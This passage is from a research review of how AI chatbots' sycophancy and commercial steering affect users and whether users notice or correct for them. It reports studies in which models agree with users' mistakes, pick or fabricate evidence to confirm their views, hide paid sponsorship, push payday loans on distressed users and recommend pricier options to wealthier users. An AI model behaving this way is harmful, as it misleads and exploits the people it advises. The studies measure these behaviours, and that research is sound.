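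What users learn about a chatbot can also go out of date, because companies keep replacing the models. Cheng and Reshidi note that OpenAI withdrew one update for being too sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann had to change the model they used to rate transcripts because the developer had retired the first one. They also found that when two OpenAI models were given the same instruction to be more sycophantic, people who talked to the older GPT-4o still converged, but people who talked to GPT-5.2 did not.

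This turnover may not prevent users from learning a usable β̄. Conlon and Schwardmann sent standard opening messages to 102 other models, and every one gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The average tilt has shown no significant trend since 2024. Users probably don't learn β̄ quickly, though. Participants in the experiment converged about as much in their first five tasks as in their last five.

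A more basic difficulty is that sycophancy may not add a fixed amount. Cheng and Reshidi define an answer as sycophantic if it is closer to the user's prior view than the model's own conclusion is. Suppose the chatbot reports the midpoint between the user's view and its own conclusion. If the first café owner favours +1 and the chatbot concludes 0, it reports +0.50, and the right correction is 50 cents. If it concludes +0.80, it reports +0.90, and the right correction is 10 cents. An owner who always subtracts 50 cents will overcorrect whenever the chatbot mostly agreed. This kind of sycophancy is also milder, since a trusting user moves too little but never moves away from the chatbot's conclusion, so it can't push people's views further apart.

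Cheng and Reshidi explain the distortion by arguing that companies want a model to look as reliable on every topic as on the ones they advertise. Very reliable sources often give answers far from what people expected, so a company has a reason to make a weaker model exaggerate. But if users check surprising answers more often, the company does better by keeping the weaker model's answers close to the user's view, where fewer people will catch its errors. In one numerical example, the company's best policy shades about 85% of the model's assessments towards the user's view and exaggerates the rest. The direction of the correct adjustment would then depend on how surprising the answer was. The adjustment would also vary by topic, because the distortion depends on how reliable the model is on that topic, so a discount learned on maths questions might not suit a tax question. This is theory and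 doesn't establish that companies train models this way, but it is a good reason not to treat β as constant.

### When the chatbot chooses the evidence

A café owner can correct a number by subtracting from it, but much of what chatbots offer is facts, examples and arguments, each of which may be true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) treats sycophancy as a bias in what evidence people see.

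In their model, the user tells the chatbot a hypothesis, and the chatbot replies with the sort of evidence you would expect if it were true. The user treats that evidence as a fair sample from the world. Suppose 100 people each give explanation A a 60% chance and explanation B a 40% chance, and 60 of them mention A to the chatbot while 40 mention B. Suppose also that evidence for A turns up 75% of the time if A is true and 25% of the time if B is. After one reply, about 55 people have seen evidence for A and are now 82% sure of it. The other 45 have seen evidence for B and give A only a 33% chance. The average belief in A is still 60%, so the group has learned nothing. If the conversations go on long enough, about 60 people become almost certain of A and 40 almost certain of B, whichever is true.

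Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule. Most people think of something like "numbers that go up by two", but the rule was just that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence, and the researchers varied how it chose that sequence.

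| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list that fitted the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The ordinary chatbot did about as much harm as the one told to confirm people's guesses. A fifth group talked to a chatbot that was told to praise them but not how to choose sequences, and 11.8% of that group found the rule. The harm seems to have come from how the chatbots chose examples more than from the flattery.

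The difference between the confirming and contradicting chatbots in how many people found the rule could be chance. Also, 16% of the random-sequence group dropped out without giving a final rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group. But this can't explain the main result, because even if everyone who dropped out had failed, about a quarter of the random-sequence group would have found the rule, which is still four times the rate with the ordinary chatbot. A larger worry is that this was a five-minute puzzle with nothing at stake, and people may be more careful about their health or savings.

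The puzzle also shows that discounting can remove overconfidence without revealing the right answer. A participant who knew that the chatbot picked sequences to fit their guess should have gained no confidence when the next sequence fitted. They still would not have learned the rule, because the chatbot never showed them the sequences that could have revealed it.

### Do people allow for what they haven't seen?

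Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, ran an experiment that came close to testing whether people do better when they know how the evidence was chosen. Batista and Griffiths did not set out to test this. In Enke's experiment, a computer drew six numbers from the set 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants estimated the average of the six. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side of 100 they had guessed, adding others only if needed to show at least three. Participants knew this procedure and had to pass a quiz on it.

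In one round, the participant saw 150, guessed "above", and then saw 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70, and the best estimate of the average of all six was 110. Averaging only the four visible numbers gives 130. The typical answer was 120, compared with 110 in a control group that saw stand-ins for the missing numbers.

Few participants consistently corrected about halfway. About 60% were best described as either correcting fully or not correcting at all. Average behaviour can therefore look like partial discounting even when the population is a mixture of people who discount properly and people who do not discount at all. The same could be true of chatbot users, and the remedy would then be different, because a small reminder to everyone would not help those who already correct.

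Most of those who failed to correct apparently never thought about the missing numbers. When Enke added a line to the screen reminding people of them, the error fell by about half. When he made the arithmetic messier without making the missing numbers harder to work out, the error grew. Feedback on six practice rounds made no difference. People with better school grades made smaller errors. This is some evidence that general reasoning skill helps people correct for selected evidence, even when everyone knows the same things about the source.

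Enke's participants had an easier task than chatbot users do. They knew the exact selection rule and could work out what a missing number was likely to be. A person who asks a chatbot about a business plan doesn't know how many objections it left out or how serious they were.

### Long conversations with a perfect reasoner

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100-round conversations between a chatbot and a user who reasoned perfectly and knew that chatbots can be sycophantic. The question had two possible answers, and the user began undecided. In each round the user voiced an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief. The chatbot drew two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and told the user about one. Some of the time it picked one at random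 and reported it honestly. Otherwise it said whatever would most support the opinion the user had just voiced, even if it had to make something up.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often users became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer. Users who assumed the chatbot was impartial almost never became that sure when it was impartial, but half did when it was sycophantic in every round. Even at 10% sycophancy, the rate was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot.

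Informed users knew the chatbot's strategy but not how often it used it, so they had to estimate the frequency as they went. They became deluded far less often, but their rate of delusion stayed above the impartial baseline when the chatbot was sycophantic in 10% to 50% of rounds. Above 50%, the rate fell because the chatbot's constant agreement revealed its sycophancy and users stopped believing it.

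The paper's title makes the risk to users who know about sycophancy sound worse than it is. A user who starts from even odds and updates correctly can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most 1 conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they thought possible. This mathematical limit doesn't apply to users who wrongly trust the chatbot, so in these simulations knowing about sycophancy removes most of the danger. The remaining risk could still matter because so many people use chatbots. Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who pointed out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

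Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that said only true things but chose which ones to mention. Compared with the fabricating chatbot, it led to better results for users who trusted it and worse results for informed users, whose rate of delusion stayed above the baseline at every level of sycophancy from 20% upwards. The researchers suspect that selective truths are harder for a suspicious user to detect. If so, making chatbots more accurate will help naive users most, and could make sycophancy harder to spot for those looking for it.

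Real users would struggle to match the simulated ones, who knew exactly how the chatbot chose its replies and how strong each piece of evidence was. But the simulated users had no other source of information. A real person may read something that contradicts the chatbot, or mention the idea to a sceptical friend, long before the hundredth round.

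## Which way AI advice leans, and for whom

Chatbots' answers to users are private, so researchers who want to measure bias have to send a model thousands of questions themselves and compare its replies with a standard for unbiased advice. The size of the bias they find depends heavily on that standard.

### Sycophancy

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 AI models with human advisers. Four came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven were open-weight models, which anyone can download. The tests ran between March and August 2025, according to the paper's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), so these are no longer the newest models.

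The researchers used three sets of messages and measured how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

| Messages | Number | Humans endorsed | Models endorsed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Forum posts whose author readers had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful or dishonest acts | 6,560 | no figure given | 47% |

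For the general requests, the human replies were popular Reddit comments and answers from professional advice columnists. The forum posts came from r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was at fault.

The main result is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The 49 is probably an average of 48, 51 and 47 percentage points, not a relative increase. On general requests, the paper labels the models' results as differences from the 39% human baseline. The average difference is 48, which puts the models at about 87%, whereas a rate 49% higher than 39% would be 58%. For the forum posts, a relative figure is impossible because the human rate is zero.

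The 87% also covers only replies that took a clear side. Cheng and colleagues left out replies that were neutral or simply helped without comment, because human checkers couldn't classify them reliably. This left 885 of the 3,027 requests for the typical model. The comparison is with Reddit's favourite comments, which may be too harsh, so some of the 48 points could come from bias in those comments.

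The forum result has a different problem, which is that random errors would look the same as a bias toward the user. The researchers chose posts whose author was in the wrong, and the models had to give one of two verdicts, so any mistake favoured the author. A model choosing between the verdicts at random would have sided with the author 50% of the time, and the models did so 51% of the time.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested whether models agree with whoever asks. They took 1,000 conflicts from the same forum and gave each model two versions, one told by the person readers had sided with and one told by the other party. A model that finds the storyteller not at fault in both versions is agreeing with whoever asks. A model answering at random would do this in 25% of cases. DeepSeek's model did it in 82% of cases through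 its API, which programmers use to build the model into their own software, and in 43% on DeepSeek's consumer website.

The study mainly examined that difference. Most people use a chatbot's website or app, but Klem and Peters cite a review in which 96% of 113 sycophancy studies tested models mainly through the API. They sent the same messages both ways and scored the replies for siding with both parties, validating the user, softening criticism and accepting the user's account of the situation. The table combines the four measures.

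| Model | Sycophantic replies through the API | Sycophantic replies on the consumer website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Three of the four models were more sycophantic on the website. Klem and Peters suspect that companies add instructions to make their consumer products warmer, though they can't confirm this from their study. Some of what they counted as sycophancy is ordinary politeness, which need not mislead anyone. Still, the less sycophantic version mostly goes to programmers, who tend to know more about how these systems behave. A member of the public who read the research and corrected for the published bias would often correct too little.

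Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight newer models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Another AI played a user who pressed for a preferred answer over five messages. The models sometimes gave way, flattered the user or otherwise favoured the user's view without good grounds. This happened in 26% of conversations with Grok 4.6, the lowest rate, 27% with GPT-6-Astra, and 64% with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest.

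The researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke failure, drafting each one twice and preferring the version on which a DeepSeek model failed, so these figures don't estimate how often the models are sycophantic in ordinary use. Comparisons within the study are more informative. Of the failures the scoring identified, 94% came after the model's first reply, so tests that send a single message, like the two above, probably miss much of the problem. Failures were most common in conversations about family and friends and least common in science and technology. A user who has learned how far to trust a chatbot on physics homework may therefore trust it too much on a family quarrel.

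The tilt also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before the user's first message and that users don't normally see. When Pulipaka and colleagues used a system prompt that put accuracy first, GPT-6-Astra's failure rate fell from 27% to 3% and Gemini's from 64% to 7%. But the models' replies also became colder. Gemini failed to respond properly to what users had said about their feelings or circumstances in 42% of the conversations designed to test this, up from 5.5%. A company that wants customers to enjoy its product therefore has a reason to keep some of the sycophancy.

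These audits find the same direction of bias as Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of 102 models, but they don't give a single estimate of its size. Klem and Peters note that two widely used tests rank the same models in opposite orders, with Gemini the most sycophantic on one and the least on the other. One test mainly measures agreement with factual claims, and the other measures protection of the user's self-image.

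### Optimism

A chatbot that praises a user's plan for a café may be flattering the user or may praise every café plan. A researcher could test this by presenting the same plan once as the user's own and once as a competitor's. Praise that disappears for the competitor is sycophancy. If the chatbot still praises the plan, it could be optimistic about café plans in general or the plan could be good, so the researcher would also need to know how similar cafés had fared.

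Pulipaka and colleagues tested a related rule, that praise, criticism and blame should match the evidence. The eight models broke it in an average of 16% of the sycophancy conversations. But the person asking usually had a stake in the answer, so the result doesn't show whether the models would have been as generous about a stranger's work.

AI investment advice is the closest parallel to advice from stock analysts. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) concerns a bias shared by trading signals from different language models. Judging by its title, the bias is towards buying. A second opinion from another model would not correct a shared bias of this kind.

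Models can also have constant biases other than optimism. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, gave models made-up investment cases with arguments on both sides. Most models favoured the shares of large companies and contrarian strategies, which bet against the prevailing trend. They often kept to their first judgment when given evidence against it. An investor who marked down every recommendation wouldn't correct this bias, because a model that favours large companies may underrate small ones.

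### Commercial steering

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as the assistant on a flight-booking website. The system prompt encouraged each model to favour airlines that paid the site a commission, but didn't require it to. Each model then had to recommend one of two flights to a user, and the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. These figures measure how readily a model favors a sponsor when its operator asks it to, not how many operators ask.

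In a second experiment, the user had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor and only wanted to book. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up the sponsored alternative almost every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the user and the settings. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stops, so a user who checked those details would have found no errors. But when GPT-5.1 mentioned the sponsored flight, it did not disclose the sponsorship at least 81% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Opus left it out at least 95% of the time.

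Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the work on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI ones. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average and the OpenAI models 53%. Such percentages are only rough, because they depend on which AI model researchers use to classify the replies. When Maier and colleagues changed the classifier, the open-weight average rose from 47% to 71% for the same replies.

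They also tried adding a sentence to the user's message. When the user asked for a neutral table of all the flights and then for the cheapest acceptable one, sponsored recommendations fell to 1% among the open-weight models and to zero among the OpenAI models. The title credits the table, but the request for the cheapest flight may account for most of the drop. When the message told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, with no table, the rate among the open-weight models fell to 2.4%. In either case the user doesn't have to estimate the model's bias, because the request leaves the model less room to act on it. This works best when the user can say in advance what makes one option better, as a traveller can with the price of a flight but a patient seeking a diagnosis can't.

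Maier and colleagues report that Google introduced ads in its AI-written search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025 and extended them to eleven more countries by December. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly earning money at an annual rate of about $100 million. An ad next to an answer doesn't necessarily bias the answer, but the experiments above concern recommendations influenced by the sponsor's interest.

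Chatbots can also tailor advertising to the user. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) points out that a request for quick weeknight recipes suggests a working parent, and that a long chat history reveals far more. The researchers built a chatbot that worked product suggestions into its replies based on the topic of conversation, and tested it with 179 people. Users of such a system would have to correct for a bias towards whichever product it had matched to them.

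### Worse questions, worse advice

Large and small investors interpreted the same ratings differently. Chatbot users may also receive different advice from one another. Klem and Peters cite earlier work in which sycophancy varied with the language of the conversation and the user's apparent ethnicity, and was particularly high for users presented as Hispanic.

Knowledge of the subject may matter too. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) reports preliminary results from 60 people with little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items by importance in imagined survival situations, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final version. The researchers scored each ranking, including the one GPT-4o recommended, by how well it matched experts' rankings.

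People who started with worse rankings got worse advice. Participants whose first ranking scored 0.1 lower got advice that scored about 0.05 lower on average, although with so few participants the true figure could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.08. For each extra item a participant wrongly included, GPT-4o's list had about 0.25 more wrong items on average. When GPT-4o repeated more of a participant's mistakes, the final ranking tended to be worse.

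Part of this may have a simpler explanation, which is that some of the survival scenarios were harder than others for both people and GPT-4o. The analysis of advice quality, as described, doesn't adjust for the scenario. GPT-4o might also have made some of the same tempting mistakes without seeing the participant's ranking. Asking it for its own ranking first would have shown whether the participant's ranking influenced its advice. Koyuturk and colleagues add that a model may repeat a user's items simply because they are already in the conversation, not from anything like a wish to please, but the effect on the user is the same.

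If the finding holds up, it changes the comparison with finance. Suppose a chatbot reports the midpoint between the user's guess and its own correct estimate of $60 for a bicycle. It tells a novice who guesses $80 that the bicycle is worth $70, and an enthusiast who guesses $64 that it is worth $62. If both believe the chatbot completely, the novice overvalues the bicycle by $10 and the enthusiast by only $2, although they are equally naive about the chatbot. Researchers who saw only the final valuations could easily conclude that enthusiasts are better at discounting biased advice.

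Koyuturk and colleagues also tested whether training helps. All participants watched a video that introduced AI and warned about sycophancy. Then 28 of them learned general techniques for writing clear prompts, while 32 learned how to counter sycophancy, for example by leaving their own assumptions out of the question and asking for criticism and evidence.

The second kind of training cut by about three quarters the odds that GPT-4o would put a participant's wrong items in the same positions the participant had. But GPT-4o repeated just as many of the wrong items, and participants' final rankings were no better than the other group's. Part of the improvement may also be chance, because the group that learned about sycophancy started out higher than the other group on a related measure of copying, so some decline was likely anyway. And because everyone saw the warning video, the comparison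 can't show whether the warning itself helped.

### Richer users, dearer products

Commercial steering is often stronger for people who seem well off. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to users whose messages suggested a privileged background and 49% of the time to those who seemed disadvantaged. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus.

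Maier and colleagues found the same pattern when they told GPT-3.5 how much money the user had. It recommended the sponsored flight in 10% to 15% of trials when the user had $500, and in 88% to 93% when the user had $200,000. Raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% made hardly any difference.

AI advice may be biased even without a sponsor. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, ran 325,000 trials in which 13 models acted as personal assistants for invented users. The assistants could look up facts about the user or read the user's emails before recommending flights, health insurance or graduate programmes from a fixed list of 200 options. No sponsor paid for favourable treatment, and the requests were identical for rich and poor users.

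Eight of the 13 models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. For five of the models, the table gives the difference in average recommended price between users in good financial shape and users in financial trouble.

| Model | Flight | Health insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +$198 | +$284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +$177 | +$217 |
| GPT-5 | +$107 | +$191 |
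| GPT-5.5 | +$92 | +$122 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +$14 | +$17 |

Most of the difference came from higher prices for the wealthy. Compared with an assistant that knew nothing about the user, one that knew the user's circumstances recommended flights that cost $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for poorer ones. For insurance, the differences were $172 more and $14 less. The very small Qwen model looked up the financial information in only 30% of trials, so it is less of an exception than it appears.

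A more expensive recommendation can be good advice if the assistant correctly infers that a wealthy user would gladly pay for a direct flight. The most informative trials are therefore those in which the user asked for the cheapest option. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap shrank to about $20, which suggests that most of their steering came from inferring what the user wanted, and that an explicit request largely overrode the inference. Setting a maximum price in dollars almost closed the gap for most of the more capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

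Users would have trouble spotting this, because the assistants rarely mentioned that a cheaper flight existed or that the user's wealth had influenced the choice. The assistants could also work out the user's finances from emails about other things. After reading two emails, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights costing $175 more to wealthy users than to poor ones. Hiding the user's job or neighbourhood generally left the gap in place, while hiding the financial information removed most of it. The users were invented, and each was either clearly rich or clearly poor, so the gaps for real people with middle incomes are probably smaller.

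If assistants offer wealthy people more expensive flights even when nobody is paying for the recommendation, then sponsorship may not explain all of the gap that Wu and colleagues measured in their study of sponsored flights.

Other results go the opposite way. When users had already chosen an airline, Llama-4 Maverick, prompted to reason step by step, interrupted with the sponsored alternative 53% of the time for disadvantaged users and 31% for privileged ones. The clearest case is payday loans, which are short-term loans at very high interest. Maier and colleagues told models to promote three sponsors that offered such loans, and then had a user describe financial distress. The two OpenAI models mentioned the lenders or their loans in all 200 trials, and the ten open-weight models did so in 958 out of 1,000. These counts come from a keyword search, which would include replies that named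 a lender to warn against it, but a check of 30 replies suggested that such warnings were rare. Wu and colleagues found a rate of 71% for the newer GPT-5.1.

Who faces commercial steering therefore depends on what the sponsor sells. An airline's sponsorship mostly steers people who look able to pay for a better seat, while a payday lender's steers people who have run out of money.

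## Whether users notice the tilt

A chatbot user usually has one conversation and, unlike a researcher, nothing to compare it with. Many users know that chatbots tend to agree with people, but they may not realise when a chatbot has just agreed with a mistake of their own.

### Novices debugging a program

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 undergraduates two faulty programs to repair. One program trained a machine-learning model to predict who earns a high income, and the other trained one to predict wine quality. The researchers had planted four errors in each program. The students knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts. They had 10 to 15 minutes for each program and used a different chatbot each time. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, but one was told to affirm whatever the student believed and never correct it. The other had no such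 instructions and usually corrected mistakes.

Nobody told the students that the chatbots differed. In an interview afterwards, seven of the 24 described a difference related to sycophancy, such as one chatbot mostly agreeing with them or offering no alternatives. Five noticed only other differences, such as formatting or depth of explanation, and twelve noticed none. So 17 students, or 71%, missed the sycophancy.

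Sycophancy had a large effect on the students' work. On average, they achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the more sycophantic one. They brought mistaken ideas to both chatbots about equally often, and followed the advice of both at similar rates. They gave the two similar ratings for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, though with only 24 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in these ratings. The students did notice some consequences, since they thought the less sycophantic chatbot had given them more alternative ideas and had improved the program more.

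Some students noticed that one session had gone badly but blamed themselves. One thought the sycophantic chatbot had been less useful because their questions were uninformed, and another thought it had offered no alternatives because their questions weren't open-ended. This mistake is easy to make when the tilt depends on the user, because the way they ask does affect the answer, whereas a customer of the bicycle appraiser would have no reason to blame their own wording.

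Neither the students' scores on a short machine-learning quiz nor how often they used AI predicted which of them noticed the tilt. But only seven students noticed it, so the analysis could have detected only a huge effect. And since all the participants were undergraduates at one university, the study can't show whether education matters.

Frequent AI users seemed to be harmed less. Before and after using each chatbot, students rated their confidence in 12 statements about the program, and the researchers scored how well that confidence matched the right answers, from −100 to 100. Sycophancy lowered the final score by about 22 points among less frequent AI users and by about 4 among frequent ones. Perhaps frequent users are more cautious about any chatbot's agreement, even when they don't notice that one chatbot agrees more than another. The sample is too small to put much weight on this.

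The study could overstate how often people miss sycophancy in daily life, because students had only fifteen minutes to get to know a chatbot, and the researchers varied how much the chatbots agreed without making either gushy, which removed a common warning sign. It could also understate the problem, because the researchers encouraged students to start from their own theories. This gave the sycophantic chatbot more mistakes to agree with and students more chances to notice.

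### Two answers side by side

People are better at noticing the tilt when they can compare two answers to the same question. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 regular chatbot users, all under 30, about 11 scenarios. For each, participants read a manipulative and a neutral answer to the same request, and the interviewer asked whether either seemed manipulative or deceptive. Participants recognised the manipulation in 310 of 374 comparisons (82.9%).

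Only 17 of the 34 participants recognised excessive flattery in a scenario where a chatbot gave the user a glowing estimate of their IQ, while 31 objected when a chatbot slipped product recommendations into advice about sleep. Flattery is harder to recognise because it resembles ordinary politeness, and several participants thought the chatbot was just being nice.

These figures are less exact than they look. The paper also reports that participants recognised an average of about 7.5 of the 11 patterns (68%), and elsewhere it implies that 25 people recognised the flattery. Interviewers explained the pattern to anyone who had missed it, and the figures may differ because some counts include people who recognised it only then. If so, the 82.9% overstates how much people recognised without help.

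Ordinary users probably notice less than this, because they don't see a neutral answer and nobody asks them to look for manipulation. One participant at first found it heart-warming that a chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication. The participant saw that the praise could be dangerous only after reading the other answer, which recommended talking to a healthcare provider.

Participants' ratings of their own AI literacy were not clearly linked to recognition. But self-ratings are a rough measure of knowledge, and specific experience seemed to help. One participant who had already caught ChatGPT giving false references recognised the same problem at once. The researchers didn't measure subject knowledge, but some participants struggled to judge answers about American elections or programming because they didn't know the topic. The nearest evidence on education is earlier research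 on manipulative website design, which Shi and colleagues cite. It found that less educated people were more susceptible to the subtler tricks, but this doesn't establish who noticed them.

Participants preferred the manipulative answer in 57 of the 310 cases where they had recognised the manipulation. One participant knew that the IQ estimate was inflated but still liked getting a definite number.

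Some users test chatbots for sycophancy by comparing answers. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users described giving the same request to several models, watching for answers that changed with the wording of the question, and pretending to be somebody else. One person with a startup deliberately suggested bad business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all. People who post about sycophancy have already noticed it, so we can't tell from the forum how many users do. The startup test also requires the user to know enough about the subject to recognise a bad idea.

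### Seeing agreement without seeing bias

A larger experiment seems to show that users notice sycophancy easily. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided alone. The researchers told participants truthfully whether their adviser was an AI or a person, but about a third of those with a human adviser didn't believe they were talking to a person.

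| | AI adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' rating of sycophancy, out of 7 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| Participants' rating of trustworthiness, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Advisers who affirmed the participant's plan | 87% | 47% |
| Average donation suggested, if any | £36.70 | £35.90 |
| Average donation chosen | £25.80 | £28.30 |

Participants correctly perceived that the AI agreed with them more than the human advisers did, and they trusted it more. But the sycophancy rating came from questions about whether the advice matched their initial opinion and whether the adviser had reassured them, and someone with a sensible plan and a wise adviser could answer yes to both. Participants who perceived more agreement were less likely to think that the adviser was trying to manipulate them, so they apparently didn't take the agreement as a sign of bias. Some of the extra trust probably had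 other causes, since ChatGPT wrote about eight times as much as the human advisers and gave more facts and reasons.

Participants could tell that ChatGPT agreed with them, but they could not see the bias in that agreement because they had no way of knowing what it would have recommended otherwise. When the researchers gave ChatGPT-5.5 the donation decision directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, its suggestions averaged about £37. Maier, Wong and colleagues attribute the difference to ChatGPT accommodating each user's perspective.

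The advice made no significant difference to donations, which averaged £30.40 among people who had no adviser. This doesn't show that participants discounted the advice. If an adviser endorses a person's plan, someone who fully believes the adviser will stick to that plan. Sycophancy also pushes generous and less generous people in opposite directions, so it might not change the average. The experiment was also too small to rule out a sizeable effect. People advised by ChatGPT gave £4.60 less on average than people with no adviser, with a margin of error of nearly £6 either way.

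Other experiments confirm that people can see agreement when researchers ask about it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) used participants' perceptions and computer analysis of the replies to check that its sycophantic and neutral chatbots behaved as intended. People can also easily see agreement in conversations they aren't part of. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 291 people each read a conversation between a chatbot and somebody else. Readers rated the sycophantic chatbots 4.1 out of 5 for sycophancy and the others 2.7. The others were instructed to challenge the user, so the contrast was greater than between most real chatbots.

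Readers who saw more flattery and eagerness to please in the chatbot trusted it less, but those who saw more uncritical agreement, another form of sycophancy, trusted it about as much as other readers did. If users react the same way in their own conversations, a company could make its chatbot seem more trustworthy by removing the flattery, even if the chatbot still agreed with users' mistakes.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss questions such as whether a four-day week should become standard. Each person talked to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, without a second chatbot for comparison. The most sycophantic version had instructions to agree even if that made it less accurate. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, that version ended up with the right answer 9% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary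 version and 82% for a version told to put accuracy first.

Participants rated the most sycophantic version about the same as the ordinary one for trust, respect and satisfaction. The accurate version did worse, scoring 3.7 out of 5 for trust to the ordinary version's 4.3. Naveed and Fain didn't ask whether participants noticed the sycophancy, and some may have noticed it and liked it. But the ratings suggest that people are used to chatbots that agree with them and find one that disagrees odd. The ordinary version already sided with users' stated opinions 72% to 80% of the time on three standard tests, where 50% would be neutral.

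### Why people miss it in their own case

The debugging study shows that general awareness of sycophancy can do little to help users notice it. When the interviewer asked about chatbots in everyday life, 12 of the 24 students described them giving inconsistent answers to keep agreeing with the user. Eight of these 12 had not noticed the sycophancy in the experiment they had just done, compared with nine of the other 12. One of the eight said of everyday chatbots that "the agreement makes me take things with a grain of salt", but blamed their own uninformed questions for doing worse with the sycophantic chatbot.

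People may make an exception for their own adviser, as Cain reports patients do for their doctors. Even someone who reasons perfectly will find it hard to recognise undeserved agreement, because they usually think their own ideas are right.

Suppose a student is 80% sure of an idea and thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot agrees with everything and a 50% chance that it agrees only with correct ideas. If the chatbot agrees, the student should raise the chance that it agrees with everything only from 50% to 56%, because a chatbot that agrees only with correct ideas would probably have agreed too. A teacher who also starts at 50% but gives the idea only a 20% chance of being right should go to 83%. This may be part of why people notice sycophancy more easily in other people's conversations.

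If the student asks about ten separate ideas of this kind and the chatbot agrees with all of them, the probability that it agrees with everything rises to 90%. The student then has good reason to think the chatbot is sycophantic, but still can't tell which of the ten ideas were wrong. So even a careful person can know about the bias and miss every instance of it.

The same reasoning suggests that subject knowledge should help users notice the tilt. An expert can recognise when the AI is agreeing with a bad idea, while a novice who is confidently wrong will take the agreement as confirmation. One of the seven students who noticed the sycophancy said that wrong information is easy to spot in a field you know well, but that they couldn't really tell in this task. The experiments so far were too small to test whether experts notice more, or didn't measure the right things.

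Users can correct for the bias without spotting it in individual cases. Once the student is sure that the chatbot agrees with all ideas, its approval is not evidence for any of them, and the student should stay 80% confident in each. A student who trusted the chatbot completely would become certain of all ten.

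## Whether users correct their decisions

Researchers compare the decisions people make after biased advice with those they make after no advice, or after advice with a different bias, to test whether people correct for bias they haven't noticed.

### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

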